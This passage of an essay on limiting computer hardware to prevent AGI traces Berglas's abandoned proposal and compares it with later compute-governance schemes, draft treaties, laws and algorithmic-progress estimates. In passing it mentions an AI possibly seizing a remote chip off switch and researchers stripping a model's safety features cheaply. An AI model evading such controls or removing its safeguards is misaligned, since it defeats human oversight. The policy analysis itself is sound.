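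Their decision to class hardware restriction as relinquishment therefore matters a good deal. A moratorium on faster chips is international regulation of a manufactured product, and if they had classed it that way, they might have judged it a difficult idea that deserved more work. A programme to destroy existing computers and return to the machines of 1990 is relinquishment by any reasonable definition, and their verdict on it is hard to dispute.

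### Berglas abandons the proposal

By the time the journal version appeared, Berglas had changed his mind about the plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy report in the footnote, citing a personal communication from him, that he no longer believed it possible "to effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI from being created".

Berglas's conclusion is bleaker than theirs. They rejected relinquishment but still had hopes for regulation and for designing AGIs that respect human values. He had stopped believing that anything could prevent AGI, including treaties, research bans and his own plan. Since his essay had offered only a delay, he could in principle have still supported the ban as a way to postpone AGI, but he had also stopped believing that anyone could restrict hardware effectively.

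His statement is about what is possible, and does not imply that he had come to think AGI safe or a delay undesirable. He must have changed his mind after January 2012, when the last draft of the essay still called for the ban, and before the survey's publication in December 2014. Sotala and Yampolskiy do not report his reasons. In the essay he already worried that existing computers might be powerful enough for AGI, but he still supported the ban then, so that worry cannot explain the change on its own.

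Berglas's change of mind counts most against the essay's hope that fear of computers would make governments act, because he gave little evidence for that hope beyond his own judgement. It does not refute his argument, and the facts about chip factories do not depend on whether he still supports the policy.

*When Computers Can Think* (Berglas, 2015), the 484-page book that replaced the essay, returns to many of the same subjects. Berglas published it himself, as an e-book in February 2015 and as a paperback in March. He still starts from natural selection and tries to predict how it would shape intelligent machines. He presents arguments for and against the view that computers will eventually think. The largest part of the book explains existing AI techniques to the general reader, including logic, Bayesian expert systems, vision, speech and robotics, with an overview of computational neuroscience.

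In the book, Berglas expects intelligent machines to develop through a succession of ever more intelligent software tools, which people will release and use along the way. He also considers how these semi-intelligent tools will affect society in the medium term. The essay had put more weight on the chance that a few clever insights would suddenly solve the problem. Gradual development would give governments more warning, but it could also make a hardware restriction harder to pass, because people would rely on each new tool. Goertzel and Pitt similarly argue that governments are unlikely to regulate AGI over speculative long-term risks once it has spread through several industries and brought obvious economic benefits.

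The publisher's description of *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity* mentions recent warnings from Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk, so the public awareness that Berglas had wanted was starting to grow. The description does not mention limiting hardware. It is short and leaves out most of a long book, so the omission is no evidence that Berglas dropped the subject, but he was no longer using the idea to introduce his work, as he had in the essay's abstract.

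## Later limits on AI computing compared with the early proposal

Berglas gave up on restricting hardware a few years before computing power became a regular subject of AI policy. Policy researchers now use the term "compute governance" for the use of control over computing power, or information about it, to govern how people develop and use AI. Like Berglas, they think hardware is easier to control than software. But most of them would not restrict ordinary computers, and many of the rules now in force require developers to report on their models but do not stop them from building any.

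### Why chips are easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that governments can detect, withhold and count computing power, and that only a few companies supply it. Governments can detect it because training a leading model typically takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre, which may draw more than 100 megawatts. The paper cites an estimate by Pilz and Heim that only about 140 centres of that size existed in 2023.

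Governments can withhold chips because anyone who wants to use one must own it or rent time on it, and the owner can disconnect it. But people can copy a published program at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Inspectors can also count chips and measure their speed much more easily than they can measure the talent of researchers. The concentration that Branwen found in chip factories extends to chip design, where Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

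Berglas could not have singled out AI chips in 2008, because the present era of AI began only around 2010 to 2012, when researchers started training large neural networks on graphics processors. AI chips have since become a separate class of hardware that regulators can target. In 2022, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

### From everyone's computers to the largest clusters

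In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes two caps on AI computing. One would limit the total computation that goes into any AI model's output to 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic operations), and the other would limit the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 FLOP/s (operations per second). Developers would also have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. When he wrote, no developer had reached the cap on total computation.

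These limits are generous by Berglas's standards. The running cap equals the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed. That is a thousand times Bostrom's estimate for a human brain and a million times Moravec's, whereas Berglas wanted each computer to fall far short of one brain. Aguirre's limits are higher because he aims to prevent superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. He admits that a cap is unlikely to prevent a dangerous AGI unless the cap is quite low, and for AGI he relies more on legal liability and licensing.

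Aguirre would enforce the caps partly through the chips themselves. A chip could refuse to connect to any chip not on an approved list, or stop working when its licence for a certain number of operations ran out. A regulator could check a chip's location by timing its replies to signed messages, since no reply can travel faster than light. He thinks existing AI chips already have the hardware for a first version. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* calls such enforcement highly speculative and warns that criminals, or even an AI, might gain control of a remote off switch.

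Others have drafted treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a global moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a detailed draft for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Sotala worked when he and Yampolskiy rejected relinquishment.

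The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Many developers had already built models above the higher limit, and between 50 and 100 such models existed by mid-2025. Developers would be allowed to keep using these models but not to train them much further. Within 120 days, governments would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a monitored facility.

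Scher and colleagues' proposal is probably the detailed policy proposal closest to Berglas's plan. Unlike his plan, it also covers combined machines, limiting their total computing power however weak or strong the individual chips are. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, so a secret training run on a permitted cluster would be possible but very slow.

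They also accept that monitoring only new chips would leave too many old ones unwatched. Unlike Berglas, they would let the old ones keep working. They acknowledge that this is less safe, because a country that broke the agreement could use its existing chips at once. If everyone had scrapped their chips and factories, rebuilding might take that country a decade or more. They chose the milder version as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept.

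Berglas's severe measure still has at least one supporter. The forum writer who judged 64 kilobytes of storage definitely safe would gladly exchange a computer with 24 gigabytes of memory for one with 512 kilobytes if that removed the danger. The writer argues that the amount of memory AGI needs is uncertain. Two megabytes is very likely too little, and the upper bound is what it would take to simulate a whole brain, which might be about a petabyte (a million gigabytes). The requirement could lie anywhere between the two, a range of nearly 500 million to one. In the writer's view, a ban on only the most powerful machines therefore relies on the hope that AGI needs them.

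Current law mostly requires much less than Berglas proposed. A training threshold is an amount of computation above which a model becomes subject to legal duties or a ban. The main Western laws, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, use thresholds to impose duties and set no maximum. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents.

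US export controls deny chips to only some people. They are meant to keep advanced AI chips from rivals, chiefly China, while American companies buy as many as they can afford. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that some buyers have tried to get around the controls by renting computing power from cloud companies.

| Measure | What it limits | Purpose | Existing machines | Enforcement |
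|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglas's severe form | Power of every computer | Prevent AGI | Society destroys them | Control of chip makers |
| Return to 1985 | Power of every computer | Prevent AGI takeover | People give them up | None proposed |
| Caps on training and running | 10^27 FLOP in total; 10^20 FLOP/s | Prevent superintelligence | Owners keep them, under the caps | Law, suppliers and features in the chips |
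| Draft agreement on superintelligence | Training above 10^24 FLOP; unmonitored clusters; some research | Prevent superintelligence | Large clusters go to monitored sites | Inspections, sanctions and, if necessary, disruption |
| EU AI Act | No maximum; duties above 10^25 FLOP | Manage serious risks | Owners keep them | Fines |
| SB 53 | No maximum; duties above 10^26 FLOP | Disclose and manage catastrophic risks | Owners keep them | Civil penalties |
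| US export controls | Foreign sales of advanced AI chips | Hold back rivals | Owners keep them | Licences |

Only the first two measures would affect someone writing letters at home. They are also the only two that would still work if an AGI turned out to need very little hardware.

Nobody seems to have documented any influence of Berglas on the later work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* does not include Berglas, Branwen, or the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy in its reference list, and a footnote describes Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to highlight the importance of computing power. The main reference list in the draft by Scher and colleagues includes Aguirre but not Berglas or Branwen. Some of these writers may still have known the essay, particularly those at Sotala's old institute. But anyone looking for a part of AI that governments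 can physically control is likely to think of chips, so the later proposals could resemble Berglas's without having been influenced by it.

### AI chips and household computers

Most of these measures are politically easier than Berglas's because they leave consumers alone, but doing so requires a workable distinction between AI hardware and other hardware. Aguirre thinks the two differ enough that most computer buyers would notice little. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* agrees that this is true for now, and recommends that governments explicitly exempt consumer hardware. It estimates that renting enough chips for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, though the speeds and prices it assumes imply about $520 million, so no hobbyist would reach that threshold by accident.

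The distinction is only one of scale, though. Scher and colleagues write that no "bright line" separates AI chips from others, so their limit applies to a cluster's total computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that nothing fundamental prevents a determined group from training a model on many linked gaming processors, with some loss of performance. Ordinary internet connections are currently too slow to make this practical, but better methods of dividing the work could change that.

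Cheaper hardware will also narrow the gap. Aguirre cites a study in which the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 30% a year. If that continued for ten years, the cluster that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost

500,000 × 0.7^10 ≈ $14,000,

about as much as a used car. The authorities would then have to monitor a great many private owners or raise the limit and accept more powerful unmonitored clusters. Berglas's moratorium would have avoided this problem, because it would have stopped consumer chips from improving as well. The exemption that makes later proposals more acceptable also makes them less durable.

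Models are also far easier to run than to train. Once a model is released, others can often run copies on modest hardware. Researchers removed the safety features of one of Meta's models with a single graphics processor and $200. A training threshold does not restrict copies already released. Berglas's limit would have applied to both running and training an AI. Aguirre's cap on speed would also apply to both, but it is set very high.

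### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less computation, threatens every fixed limit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure it. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, and assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the FLOP used to train it, k is the benefit of extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by some amount in a year while k stays the same, developers can reach the old capability with less computation, by a factor of exp(rise in b ÷ k).

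To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share data and methods, so differences in capability should come mainly from computation. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The computation needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 5 × 10^23 FLOP (10^26 ÷ 6^3) after three years.

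The estimate is very uncertain. Two of the Llama families give fourfold and fivefold reductions a year, and the third gives a twentyfold reduction, which the researchers find suspicious. Their full range runs from no reduction to fiftyfold. They also lacked the data to test whether the rate differs between small and large training runs, so they assume it is the same. The table applies different rates to the same example and compares the results with the limits in the draft agreement. The threefold rate is an earlier estimate that Scher and colleagues use.

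| Yearly reduction | FLOP needed after three years | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | Banned |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | Banned |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | Allowed with approval |
| 50 times | 8 × 10^20 | Allowed without approval |

At the sixfold rate, the computing needed for a capability that starts exactly at the banned level of 10^24 would fall to 10^22 in about two years and seven months. Anyone with 16 H100s could then reach that capability in a week without telling the authorities.

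Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better training methods as well. They worry about both steady progress and sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have brought as much improvement as about two years of ordinary progress. Another approach to AI might need far less hardware from the start. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

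If the draft is right, governments that limit hardware will soon need to control programmers as well, which Berglas thought hopeless. This may be easier now in one respect, because serious experiments with today's methods still need large computers, which inspectors could monitor. But it would be hard to stop people from thinking about algorithms or testing them on small machines.

Algorithmic progress is less of a problem for regulators who only want to oversee the leading developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a company with more chips can use the same better methods and stay ahead, so the most capable models may continue to come from a few large data centres. That lead does little to serve Berglas's aim of preventing AGI, because if a certain level of ability is dangerous, it is still dangerous when a small group reaches it years after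 the leaders.

Even for the leaders, a fixed threshold can go out of date, and the same paper recommends that regulators review thresholds at least once a year. If better methods let a developer build a leading model with less than 10^26 FLOP, SB 53's threshold would not by itself cover it, and Aguirre's cap would allow a run more than ten times as large.

Computing power is arguably also a significant driver of algorithmic progress, as the paper notes. Researchers need it to try out new methods, so a chip shortage could slow this progress. A threshold for single training runs would slow it much less, because a company could stay below the threshold and use the rest of its chips for experiments. Limits on the total supply of chips, such as Berglas's proposal or the export controls, seem better suited to slowing research.

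### How long could limits delay AI?

The length of any delay depends heavily on how many countries accept the limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the limits elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These figures cover only the time needed to match the leading models, and nobody knows how much longer a developer would need to build a superintelligence.

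Export controls don't restrict developers in the countries that impose them, so they may hold back a rival without delaying AI elsewhere. The rival's shortage may also be temporary. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes buyers smuggling chips to evade the controls, and warns that denying China chips gives it a stronger reason to build its own supply chain. A worldwide limit would prevent unrestricted countries from moving ahead faster, but it would need the agreement of the governments that now use export controls to stay ahead.
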